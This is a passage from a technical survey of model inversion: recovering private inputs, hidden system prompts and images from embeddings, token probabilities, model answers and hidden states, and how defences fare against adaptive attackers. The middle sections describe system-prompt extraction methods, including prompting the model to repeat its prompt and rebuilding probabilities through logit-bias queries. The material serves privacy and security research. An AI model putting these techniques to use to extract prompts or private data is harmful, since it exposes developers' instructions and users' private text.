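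DAEI trained at $\sigma = 0.01$ still had a BLEU of 39.7 when the actual noise was twice as large. On unfamiliar text, its BLEU was 72.2 for a set of toxic prompts but 7.9 for news articles, where even Vec2Text without noise scored only 10.2.

The assumption that the attacker never sees a clean embedding is probably too favorable to the defender. If the system draws new noise for every query, the attacker can submit one of its own texts 100 times and average the embeddings, which cuts the noise to a tenth. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. An attacker who knows that the system uses a public model such as GTR-base can also compute clean embeddings itself. Either way, it could then train the denoiser on ordinary pairs of noisy and clean embeddings.

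Their comparison with ZSInvert, which trains no inverse and instead searches using texts proposed by a language model, shows that two texts can have very similar embeddings but share few words. On GTE-base, the texts ZSInvert found had an average cosine similarity of 0.964 to the originals in the embedding space, higher than the 0.921 for Vec2Text without noise, but ZSInvert's BLEU score was only 1.0 out of 100.

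### Hidden prompts and next-token probabilities

Many companies build services by placing a hidden prompt before the user's input. The language model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Morris and colleagues recover the hidden prompt from these probabilities, which form a prediction vector with tens of thousands of classes.

They first checked how long the list of probabilities retains traces of earlier words. In 100 Wikipedia texts, they replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym and compared the probabilities with those for the original text. Far from the replaced word, the probabilities of likely tokens hardly changed, but many bits in the stored values still differed. As with the image classifier AlexNet, much of the information was in the small probabilities.

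The attacker takes the logarithm of the 32,000 probabilities from Llama-2 and cuts the list into 42 pieces of up to 768 numbers. A small network converts each piece into a vector that T5, used again here, can take as input in place of a token, and T5 generates the prompt. Morris and colleagues trained this system on 2.33 million prompts of up to 64 tokens. It recovered 26.6% of similar prompts exactly from Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, and 23.4% from the chat version, which was further trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

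An attacker can also simply ask the model for its prompt. Morris and colleagues tried 20 requests designed to make the model repeat it. The best one recovered 36.5% of prompts exactly from the original Llama-2, more than the trained inverse did, but none from the chat version. The inverse is therefore most useful against models trained to keep their prompts secret.

The attack transferred only partly to other models. When Morris and colleagues applied the network trained on the 7-billion-parameter chat model to the 70-billion-parameter one, token F1 fell from 75.8% to 43.1%. The network also needed nearly the whole list of probabilities. However, Morris and colleagues seem to have removed entries only after training. An attacker who retrained the network on short lists might do better, as Yang and colleagues did with images.

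Few services publish the whole list of token probabilities, but an attacker can reconstruct it if the service lets users add a bias to a token's score, as some do. The attacker requests only the most likely token and searches for the smallest bias that makes token $i$ rank first. If that bias is 3.2, token $i$ is $e^{-3.2}$ (about 4%) as likely as the token that ranks first without the bias. Each token takes one query per bit of precision, so 32,000 tokens at 16 bits would take 512,000 queries.

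### Compressing the probabilities and using more of them

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, greatly reduced this cost with an attack they call PILS. It relies on the last step of a language model. The model summarises the text so far in a vector $h$ of $D$ numbers and multiplies it by a matrix with one row $w_i$ for each token to get the logits. Llama-2 computes its 32,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers. The softmax then subtracts the same amount from every logit, and this amount disappears if the attacker subtracts the log-probability of one fixed token $r$ from the others:

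$$\log p_i - \log p_r = (w_i - w_r)^{\top} h .$$

Each token gives one linear equation in $h$. With $D$ suitable tokens and the fixed token, the attacker has a vector that contains all the information in $h$ and determines all the other probabilities. The attacker doesn't need to know the matrix, because it is the same for every prompt and the inversion network can learn to account for it.

For example, suppose four tokens have rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and $h$ is (2, 1). The logits are 2, 1, 3 and 0. Subtracting the last token's log-probability from the other three gives 2, 1 and 3 again. The first two are the entries of $h$, and the third is their sum, so it adds no information.

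In practice, Nazir and colleagues use $D + 100$ randomly chosen tokens, because some rows are nearly redundant. They estimate that an attacker would need about 4,600 probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of 100,277. Needing fewer probabilities lets them observe more of the model's reply. The model produces a new list of probabilities at every token, and PILS compresses each list and gives the whole sequence to T5.

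The table shows the share of prompts recovered exactly from Llama-2 Chat. The coding prompts and conversational requests come from datasets the attacks were not trained on. Output2prompt (2024) is a trained attack that uses only the text of the model's answers.

| Attack | Similar prompts | Coding prompts | Conversational requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, standard version | 17.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
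| Morris and colleagues, tuned for this model | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Output2prompt | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| PILS, 1 step | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| PILS, 16 steps | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| PILS, trained on 16 steps, given 32 | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| PILS, trained on 32 steps, given 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

With one step, PILS does about as well as the standard version of the older attack, which supports the claim that the compression loses nothing. The large gains come from the extra steps. Nazir and colleagues observed that a word of the prompt often became recoverable when the model wrote the same word or a related one. For example, "afraid" appeared in one reconstruction after the model wrote "fear". Chat models tend to restate a request when answering, and details from the end of a long prompt may not come up until later in the answer. This would also explain why an attack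 trained on 16 steps improves so much when given 32.

System messages, which contain a developer's standing instructions, are the most obvious target, but PILS recovers them much less accurately. Its BLEU was 7.7% and 10.8% on two collections of system messages, compared with 79.4% on ordinary prompts. Training on 50 examples from each collection raised token F1 from 38.3% to 50.7% on one and from 34.1% to 43.7% on the other. Nazir and colleagues suspect that chat models' training discourages them from revealing system messages. In addition, they had trained PILS on ordinary instructions, which are shorter than system messages and look different.

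PILS also transfers poorly between models. When trained on Llama-2 Chat and applied to Mistral 7B Instruct, it had a token F1 of 37.7%, well below Output2prompt's 61.0%. Probabilities contain more information than text, but each model encodes a prompt in them differently, while the meaning of a written answer depends little on which model wrote it.

### Prompts from answers alone

Output2prompt's results show that returning only text and always choosing the most likely token does not fully protect a service's prompt, although Morris and colleagues had suggested it could. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, improve on output2prompt with Inv²A, which uses the target language model itself as the decoder. They argue that a model that can turn a question into an answer already contains much of what is needed to recover the question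 from the answer. However, a language model rarely produces the question when given the answer directly, and in their test with GPT-2 this gave a BLEU of only 4.75%.

Inv²A therefore trains an encoder, made from half of T5 and a linear layer, that converts the answer into vectors for the language model to read in place of a prompt. The language model's weights stay fixed. In the first phase of training, the attacker samples several answers to each prompt and trains the encoder to give similar representations to answers that share a prompt. In the second phase, the attacker trains the encoder on pairs of answers and prompts to make the language model write the right prompt. If the attacker has several answers to the same system prompt, the encoder processes them separately and joins the results.

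On eight collections of user prompts, Inv²A recovered 10.4% of prompts exactly from a single Llama-2 Chat answer, compared with 4.0% for Output2prompt trained on the same data. Given eight answers per system prompt, it recovered only 0.4% of them exactly, although BLEU rose from 21.3% to 24.3%. It matched Output2prompt's performance with 20% to 30% of the training data. However, the attacker needs the target model's weights, which limits the attack to services built on open models.

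Attacks of this kind cannot recover some prompts, because different prompts can lead to the same answer. Ye and colleagues give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both lead to "2". The model's output probabilities might still distinguish the two prompts.

### Hidden states inside a language model

In split inference with a language model, the server receives intermediate features, which papers on language models call hidden states. Unlike an embedding, these include a separate vector for every token. In Llama-3 8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, while identifying the token takes only about 17 bits. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng et al., 2025) points out that outside auditors may also receive hidden states, because they help detect false statements and attempts at misuse.

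Dong and colleagues' trained attack doesn't need the model's weights. The attacker submits their own texts to the model, records the hidden states, and trains T5 to turn those states back into text. An added layer converts the hidden states to the size T5 expects. All results below are for hidden states from the middle of the network.

| Target model | Test prompts | Exact | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
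| Llama-3.1, 8B | Similar to the training prompts, 26 tokens on average | 61.4% | 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | General requests, 89 tokens | 13.0% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | System prompts, 177 tokens | 0% | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.3, 70B | Long descriptions of mental-health problems | 2.0% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.3, 70B | Long coding problems | 0% | 60.4% |

For the long prompts, the attacker trained on fewer than 9,500 general requests, and the table shows the best result from three limits on the length of the training texts. The attack's success depended on how closely the private text resembled the attacker's training text, and the larger model was not safer. The attack on the smaller models also did far better on mental-health descriptions than on coding problems, and longer training did not eliminate the difference. On long texts, the reconstructions read well but sometimes left out whole sentences,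 especially from the middle or the end.

### Searching with the weights

An attacker with the weights can search for the text instead. Gradient steps don't work on tokens directly, so Dong and colleagues first look for input vectors that reproduce the observed hidden states, then replace each with the nearest token in the vocabulary. In deep layers the gradients become so large that this method fails, so they restrict the search by building every input vector from a fixed set of basis vectors and keeping the coefficients within bounds. The table shows results for 479 short prompts to a 32-layer Llama-2.

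| Hidden states from layer | Search | Exact | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Direct | 52.6% | 88.2% |
| 8 | Direct | 6.1% | 87.9% |
| 8 | With basis vectors | 48.2% | 82.6% |
| 16 | With basis vectors | 31.7% | 69.1% |
| 24 | With basis vectors | 27.4% | 75.3% |
| 32 | With basis vectors | 4.0% | 56.0% |

The decline with depth reflects the search as much as the hidden states. At layer 8, a better search raised exact recovery from 6% to 48%, and token F1 was higher at layer 24 than at layer 16. The trained attack's 61.4% from the middle of Llama-3.1 also suggests that the hidden states still contain the information, although that result is for a different model and for prompts like those the attack was trained on.

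The search did better on long texts. It recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle of Llama-3 with a token F1 of 86.9%. When Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialised in programming, was given long coding problems, the search recovered up to 64% of them exactly. The search needs no training, so its results don't depend on whether the attacker has similar texts. It also made different errors, replacing the right words with stray words from other languages.

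An attacker with the weights of a model such as Llama could search for the text one token at a time, because each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker would try all 128,000 candidates for the first token, keep the one whose hidden state matches, and go on to the second. For 4,112 tokens this takes at most 526 million comparisons, which is a lot of computing but not impossible. Dong and colleagues rule out trying every possible text because there are far too many combinations, but a token-by-token search doesn't have to try them all. *Inverting the Hidden* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that text is recoverable from hidden states because it is made of discrete tokens. As with one-to-one image features, noise or rounding can still make the right candidate hard to identify.

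An attacker with exact weights and clean hidden states has little need for a trained inverse when the input is text, but small departures from these conditions change that. Dong and colleagues attacked a medical version of Llama-3 using the weights of the original. The search had a token F1 of 32.1% on mental-health descriptions, compared with up to 97.9% with the correct weights. Training a shadow model to imitate the medical version's hidden states raised the figure only to 43.4%. By contrast, an inversion network trained on Llama-3.1 reached 78.6% on Llama-3 without adjustment. The search also recovered nothing meaningful from hidden states with added noise. A trained inverse remains the better choice for an attacker who can query a model but lacks its exact weights, or who has noisy data or a large volume of it.

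### Images inside a language model

Vision-language models accept a picture and a question about it. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, and another layer converts these into the form that the language model uses for words. Jin and colleagues asked whether the picture can still be recovered after the language model's layers have processed it.

Jin and colleagues analyse this by separating changes to the picture that matter for privacy, $c$, from other changes, $u$. Let $J_c$ and $J_u$ be the derivatives of the hidden states with respect to each. If a private detail affects the hidden states in the same way as a change in lighting, an attacker cannot tell which of them occurred. They therefore remove from each column of $J_c$ the part that is a linear combination of the columns of $J_u$, and call the smallest singular value of the remaining matrix $\gamma$. If $\gamma$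 is above zero and some smoothness conditions hold, there is a decoder that recovers $c$ for pictures near the given one. A small error $e$ in the hidden states then causes an error in $c$ of at most about $\lVert e \rVert / \gamma$.

Suppose the hidden state is two numbers, $c + u$ and $u$. Then $J_c$ is (1, 0) and $J_u$ is (1, 1). Removing the part of $J_c$ that lies along $J_u$ leaves (0.5, −0.5), which has length 0.71, so errors grow by a factor of at most 1.41. The attacker can recover $c$ by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives the same bound. If the hidden state were only $c + u$, nothing would remain after the removal, and the attacker could not recover $c$.

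Jin and colleagues found positive values of $\gamma$ at every depth they measured. They could test only selected details and a limited number of pictures. The result guarantees only that a decoder exists for inputs close to each picture, not that an attacker could train one.

Their attack, RASR, provides that evidence. The attacker has the weights of the layers on the device but still trains an inverse, because a picture has no fixed vocabulary of valid values to match against and a search from scratch has to cover a vast continuous space. One network predicts all the text tokens in a single pass. Another works backwards through the model's stages, from hidden states to the language model's input vectors, then to the image encoder's features, then to pixels. The attacker then uses the weights to refine both results, trying alternatives for the least certain tokens and adjusting the picture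 until its hidden states match the intercepted ones.

Across five datasets on Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, RASR reconstructed images with roughly half the mean squared error of the strongest earlier attacks and recovered up to 99% of the text tokens. This is a clear improvement, but mean squared error alone doesn't show whether a face in the picture would be recognizable or a document readable.

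## Defences and how they have fared

An inversion network can fail against a defended system because it was trained without the defence. Suppose a client model sends 64 channels of features, then switches to sending them in a different, fixed order. A network trained on the old order produces nonsense. But an attacker who queries the model again and retrains gets the same images as before, because the features still contain the same information.

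In a fair test of a defence, the attacker retrains the inversion network, and any shadow model it relies on, on defended outputs. The attacker also knows how the defence works and lacks only its secret random numbers. Researchers call this adaptive evaluation. Shuffling a vision transformer's tokens fails this test because a network can learn to restore their order.

### Distance correlation

One way to make features less revealing is to train the client model to weaken their statistical link with the inputs. Distance correlation measures this link by asking whether inputs that lie far apart also have features that lie far apart. For a batch of $n$ examples, let $a_{ij}$ be the distance between inputs $i$ and $j$, and $b_{ij}$ the distance between their features. Subtracting each row's and column's mean and adding back the overall mean gives $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$. Then

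$$\mathrm{DCOR}^2 = \frac{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} A_{ij}^2 \, \sum_{ij} B_{ij}^2}} .$$

The client and server together minimise

$$\alpha_1\, \mathrm{DCOR}(x, f(x)) + \alpha_2\, L\big(y, s(f(x))\big),$$

where $L$ is the classification loss. The client can compute the first term without the server.

A low distance correlation does not guarantee that features are hard to invert. Suppose the private records are 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the client sends them unchanged, $\mathrm{DCOR}^2$ is 1. If it sends 2, 4, 1 and 3 instead, $\mathrm{DCOR}^2$ falls to 5/13, or about 0.38. Each record still has its own feature, so a retrained decoder recovers all four. Pasquini and colleagues point out that an active server can exploit this by designing a feature space that has low distance correlation but that its own decoder can invert, and then steering the client model into it.

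The server can also counter the defence more simply, by scaling up its own loss. When Pasquini and colleagues ran FSHA on MNIST, a weight of $\alpha_1 = 100$ did not affect the attack. Much larger weights, up to 10,000, stopped it, but only because the privacy term overwhelmed everything else and the client model could no longer learn any task. Multiplying the server's loss by 25 made the attack work again even at those weights. A client could limit the size of the gradients it accepts, but this would also slow training with an honest server.

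Against a passive server, the results are more mixed. Erdoğan and colleagues ran UnSplit against client models three layers deep. UnSplit needs no retraining because it fits its clone to whatever features it receives. On MNIST, the reconstruction error was 0.083 with $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and 0.078 with $\alpha_1 = 1$, compared with 0.065 without the defence. This comparison is not exact, because the undefended model had trained for twice as many epochs. The server's clone classified images as well as the client's model. The Fashion-MNIST test is even less informative, because the attack's error without the defence was higher than that of a plain grey image.

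Zhu and colleagues ran a clearly adaptive test. They added the same distance-correlation term to the loss of SDAR's shadow model so that the model would learn to imitate a defended client. The table shows the results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 at split level 7. The distance-correlation term has weight $\alpha$, and the classification loss has weight $1 - \alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | SDAR's error | Classifier's training accuracy |
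|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0220 | 96.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.0257 | 96.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.0314 | 94.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.0414 | 94.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.0433 | 74.6% |

Zhu and colleagues reject the defence because the reconstructions remained recognisable even at 0.8, where the classifier had become much worse. The defence did better at 0.4, nearly doubling the reconstruction error while lowering accuracy by two percentage points. This is a real reduction in leakage, though PSNR fell only from about 16.6 to 13.8 dB. Accuracy was measured on training data, so it could fall by a different amount on new images.

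Ordinary regularisation gave little protection against SDAR in tests. Dropout, which switches off random features during training, raised SDAR's error only from 0.0220 to 0.0250 at a rate of 80%, while training accuracy fell to 40.2%. Penalties on large weights made almost no difference. The shadow model was trained with the same regularisation as the client, so it learned to behave similarly.

### Conditional entropy and the shape of the client model

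Conditional entropy maximisation, a 2025 proposal for split inference, targets the attacker's remaining uncertainty more directly. It trains the client model to raise $h(x \mid z)$, the entropy of the input once the attacker has seen the features. For an input with $d$ dimensions, a standard result in information theory limits every attacker, including one that retrains:

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2\pi e}\, e^{2h(x \mid z)/d} .$$

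In the earlier example of two correlated numbers with the feature $z = x_1 + n$, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{0.18}$, or about 0.42. The best attacker's error is 0.59, so the bound holds. Without noise, the attacker knows $x_1$ exactly, the entropy falls to minus infinity, and the bound drops to zero even though the true error is 0.18. In practice, the client must also estimate the entropy from samples. If the estimate is too high, the guarantee fails, as happened with estimates of the Fisher information bound on real images.

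Changing the client model's size is simpler. Narrower layers weakened SDAR in most of the tests by Zhu and colleagues, and they need less computation on the client than wide ones. Deeper client models need more computation and give uncertain protection. In *Guarding the Middle*, an ordinary inversion network attacked a ResNet-18 that already used some noise and averaging. On CIFAR-10, the SSIM of its reconstructions fell from 0.762 after the first residual block to 0.547 after the second and 0.035 after the third. This drop may partly reflect a weak attack, since SDAR was still improving against a ResNet-20 client that held every convolutional layer.

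### Noise in training and noise in the features

Clients can add noise to their weight updates or to the features they send, and the choice matters a great deal. Differentially private training does the former. For a batch of $B$ examples, the client shortens each example's gradient $g_i$ to a length of at most $C$ and adds normally distributed noise:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

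Gawron and Stubbings (2022), in *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks Against Differentially Private Split Learning*, ran FSHA on MNIST against a client that trained this way. With the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ at 10, the reconstructions were poor after 10,000 rounds and very accurate after 100,000. With $\varepsilon = 100$, they were already much better after 10,000 rounds. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the error was still much higher after 100,000 rounds, though it was falling steadily.

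Gawron and Stubbings conclude that differential privacy can at most delay the attack, and describe low reconstruction errors at arbitrary values of $\varepsilon$. The low error at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is an extrapolation. At a given noise level, more rounds use up more of a client's privacy budget, so a client that stops when its budget runs out might stop before the attack succeeds. FSHA trains its decoder and discriminator while the defence is active, so the test is adaptive.

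The hijacking attack can succeed against differentially private training because that training limits what the weights reveal about the training records, while the server receives the features. For example, a client model that always returns its input, $f(x) = x$, has weights that don't depend on any training record, so $\varepsilon$ is zero, yet it sends every record to the server in full. Noise in the updates can delay hijacking by making the client model harder to steer, but it does not hide the input once the model has learned the server's encoding.

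Adding noise to the features changes what the server sees. Zhu and colleagues argue against using such noise to provide a formal guarantee, because the features would have to look almost the same for any two inputs and would be useless for classification. They did not test this. Their objection applies to strict guarantees, but preventing an accurate reconstruction can require much less noise than hiding every difference between two inputs, as the bound for training records shows.

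*The Art of Mixology* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of noise while fine-tuning the language model Qwen3-1.7B. The attack, SIP, trains an inversion network on auxiliary text. The table gives the model's accuracy, followed by the ROUGE-L score of the attacker's reconstructions. A lower ROUGE-L score means better protection.

| Task | No defence | Noise on gradients | Noise on features |
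|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar (CoLA) | 83.8% / 62.2% | 84.5% / 57.3% | 78.6% / 39.2% |
| Judging sentiment (SST-2) | 95.6% / 67.2% | 95.8% / 68.0% | 97.1% / 48.5% |
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | 86.3% / 77.2% | 83.1% / 76.1% | 79.4% / 59.5% |
| Judging whether one text implies another (RTE) | 87.0% / 75.8% | 61.0% / 75.0% | 58.5% / 54.2% |

Gradient noise barely affected the attack, even on RTE, where it lowered task accuracy by 26 percentage points. Feature noise reduced the leak on all four tasks, but much of the text could still be recovered. An attacker who trains specifically for the noise might recover more, as happened with noisy text embeddings.

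*Guarding the Middle* adds noise to the input images and then averages features across groups of at least three clients. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, noise alone lowered the SSIM of reconstructions from 0.949 to 0.922, averaging alone lowered it to 0.752, and the two together lowered it to 0.547. Accuracy fell by 2 to 2.5 percentage points. Results for other networks were mixed. On a small convolutional network with street-number photographs, where the attack hardly worked even without the defence, the SSIM rose from 0.111 to 0.161.

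The noise in the combined defence had a standard deviation of 0.1. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the distance between two CIFAR-10 images can be as large as $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$, so this much noise gives a whole image almost no formal privacy. Clients also have to trust a separate server with their individual features, which it then averages. The inversion network's stated training objective uses features without noise or averaging, so these results do not clearly meet the adaptive standard.

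### Orthogonal projections

LightSplit, the defence of Cihangiroglu and colleagues, discards part of the features before they leave the client. The client flattens its features into a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers and multiplies it by a fixed random matrix $R$ with $k$ perpendicular columns of length 1. It sends only

$$\tilde z = R^{\top} z ,$$

which has $k$ numbers. In the simpler version, the server computes $R\tilde z$ to return to $d$ dimensions and feeds the result to its own layers.

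Suppose $z$ is (3, 1) and $R$ has the single column $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The client sends about 2.83, and the server gets back (2, 2). The features (4, 0) would give exactly the same result, so no decoder can tell them apart. Random projections roughly preserve distances between points if $k$ is large enough, which is why the server can still separate classes. The client can add a penalty that pulls the projected features of each class towards their average:

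$$L_{\mathrm{WCC}} = \sum_{c} \frac{1}{|S_c|} \sum_{i \in S_c} \lVert \tilde z_i - \mu_c \rVert^2 .$$

Here $S_c$ is the set of examples of class $c$ in the batch and $\mu_c$ is their mean.

The threat model is a passive server that knows $R$ in U-shaped split learning. Cihangiroglu and colleagues exclude attacks on labels and leave active attacks by the server, such as FSHA, to gradient checks that clients can run. They claim no formal guarantee and accept that the server may learn what an average member of a class looks like.

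This is their most convincing test because they retrained SDAR on the projected features. On CIFAR-10 at split level 4, sending an eighth as many numbers lowered the SSIM from 0.832 to 0.524. With a penalty weight of 0.01, it fell to 0.374. Raising the weight to 0.1 gave an SSIM of 0.527, but the LPIPS score continued to worsen, so the benefit of the penalty depends on the measure. A compressor that the client trained for classification reduced the SSIM only to 0.678.

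LightSplit's eightfold compression also cuts network traffic from 152.6 to 19.1 gigabytes for five clients training for 100 passes on CIFAR-10. But accuracy fell from 87.2% to between 82.0% and 84.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 59.5% to between 51.3% and 56.5% on CIFAR-100, depending on the compression and the server's method. These figures are for clients that share their first layers. When each client kept its own first layers, a penalty weight of 0.01 cut CIFAR-10 accuracy by a third or more in relative terms.

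The headline result against FORA, a sevenfold reduction in reconstruction quality, was measured with a reference decoder that a real attacker could not train. With the decoder a real attacker would have, LPIPS rose from 0.467 to between 0.628 and 0.652, a factor of 1.34 to 1.40.

The UnSplit test is weaker evidence. The reconstructions were uniformly black, and the errors were identical for every compression ratio and every random projection, which suggests that the search had broken down. The attacker lifted the features back to $d$ dimensions and ran the original search. An adaptive attacker would also apply $R$ to the clone's features, so that the search compares two sets of projected features.

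### Mixing examples in language models

Chen and colleagues' defence, MixGuard, hides each private text among others while a client fine-tunes a language model through U-shaped split learning. The server is passive and may know how the defence works, but it does not know the client's random numbers or mixing texts.

The client runs the private text and several others through its own layers and sends weighted mixtures of their hidden states. It chooses the weights so that the other texts cancel out later. With one private hidden state $h$ and one other, $u$, the mixtures could be

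$$q_1 = 2h + u, \qquad q_2 = h + u, \qquad q_1 - q_2 = h .$$

The server could also subtract, so the client first multiplies the set of mixtures by a secret invertible matrix $B$. The server processes each message separately. The client then applies $B^{-1}$ to the results and subtracts.

The subtraction would give exactly the right answer if the server's layers were linear, but a language model's layers are not. If the server squared its inputs, for example, the result would be $3h^2 + 2hu$ instead of $h^2$, even without $B$. The client therefore trains a small network on public text to correct the result. It also inserts secret tokens into its texts and adds noise to the gradients it returns.

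This preserved most of the model's usefulness. Qwen3-1.7B answered 45.5% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K correctly, compared with 46.9% without the defence. SIP's ROUGE-L score on the same dataset fell from 76.0% to 4.2%. On a task that turns structured data into sentences, the model's BLEU score fell from 43.2% to 39.7%. Each example took 0.113 seconds and 40 megabytes of traffic, compared with 0.037 seconds and 8 megabytes.

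Chen and colleagues also trained inverses specifically against MixGuard. One learned from the public texts that the client sends while training its correction network, when the server sees both the mixtures and the plain hidden states. Another learned from different public text, using random matrices that the attacker generated. The highest score, 29.2% on GSM8K, came from the second approach without secret tokens. That is far below the undefended 76.0%, but seven times the score of the standard attack.

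These adaptive tests do not cover one possible weakness. Whatever $B$ is, some weighted sum of the messages exactly equals the private hidden state, and the client relies on this to undo the mixing. Chen and colleagues used three messages in their experiments on the number of mixed texts, so an attacker would need to find only three coefficients, which are the same for every token. If the client's layers start from public weights, an attacker could compute the hidden state of each possible first token and check which one is close to a weighted sum of the messages. Fine-tuning would make the match less exact, and the recovered text would still contain the secret tokens.

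### Altered predictions

A service that returns prediction vectors can protect its users by altering them before release. The data-poisoning defence that Zhou, Ye and colleagues proposed in 2024 does this so that an attacker who queries the classifier to collect image-prediction pairs trains an inversion network on misleading examples. The service does not have to retrain the classifier.

A service can misrepresent the small scores without changing the top class, for example by returning 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 instead of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. But if it always swapped the last two scores, an inversion network trained on its answers would learn to undo the swap. A fixed rule destroys information only if it maps different vectors to the same one. Even then, the attacker can train on what remains, as Yang and colleagues did with truncated vectors.

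Random changes to the predictions are harder for an attacker's model to learn to compensate for, but a service must give the same answer each time someone submits the same image, or an attacker can average the answers. The changes also make the probabilities less reliable for users who need them, for example to judge how certain a diagnosis is, even if the top class stays correct. Label-only attacks still work as long as the top class is correct.

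### Encryption and secret sharing

Cryptography can keep the server from reading the features, so retraining an inversion network doesn't help. With homomorphic encryption, the client encrypts its features and the server computes on them without decrypting them. The server sees its own layers, the ciphertexts and the size of each message, but only the client can read the results. An active server could still try to disrupt training.

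Common homomorphic encryption schemes support only addition and multiplication, so the server must approximate other functions, such as ReLU, with polynomials. Zhu and colleagues consider this too resource-intensive for deep networks in split learning. Chen and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B with an architecture designed for encryption would require 4,455 seconds of computation and 1,920 megabytes of traffic per example, about 120,000 times the computing time and 240 times the traffic of undefended split learning. A single pass through 1,000 short texts would take about 52 days. Small image classifiers need far fewer operations, and most of the encrypted systems that Chen and colleagues list were built for classification.

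Function secret sharing requires two servers but avoids computing on ciphertexts. The client hides a feature by adding a random mask, so that 7 with a mask of 5 becomes 12, and sends the masked value to both servers. Each server also holds one share of the function, adjusted for the mask. The servers evaluate their shares separately, and their results add up to the correct output. Neither server alone can recover the feature, because every value is equally likely when the mask is random and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit. The protection disappears if the servers pool what they hold. Zhu and colleagues object that secure multiparty computation adds so much computing and communication that it defeats the purpose of split learning, though they did not measure this overhead.

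Neither method limits what the finished model reveals about its training records. A client who wants to publish the model or share its weights still needs differentially private training to limit that leakage.
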